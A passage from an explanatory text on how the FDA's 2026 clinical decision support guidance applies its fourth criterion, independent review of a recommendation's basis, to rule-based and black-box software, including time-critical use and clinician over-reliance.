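4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) sets out what the agency expects under the fourth criterion. The developer should state the purpose and intended users, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language the logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The FDA also warns against overloading the user with information. These are recommendations, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way.

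One of the FDA's examples that fails the criterion is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA objects that the doctor cannot tell which information the program considers, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A Mamdani system with a printed rule base and trace would remove the objections about inputs and influential variables, but not the one about validation data, where most published fuzzy systems are weakest.

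The criterion does not exclude black boxes. The FDA mentions AI and machine learning among the methods a developer may summarise for users, and it asks for the same kind of background information however complex the software is. The mammogram example suggests that the developer of a black box would have to disclose a good deal to meet the criterion.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion however readable it is, because the FDA considers that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without explaining when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples make some cases clear. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings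 to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating is a device. The invented risk score would also be a device if a ward used it as an alarm, even though a nurse could learn its six rules in a minute. A system like the one for transplant patients would have a better chance of not being a device, because it works from separate laboratory results and the doctor has time to review its recommendations.

Clinicians can use software that meets all four criteria without the FDA reviewing it as a device, so their check replaces the regulator's. This is reasonable if clinicians catch errors when they can see the reasons for a recommendation. But if they tend to accept advice because it is clear, a readable rule base with a wrong rule could receive less scrutiny than a black box that the FDA had to review.
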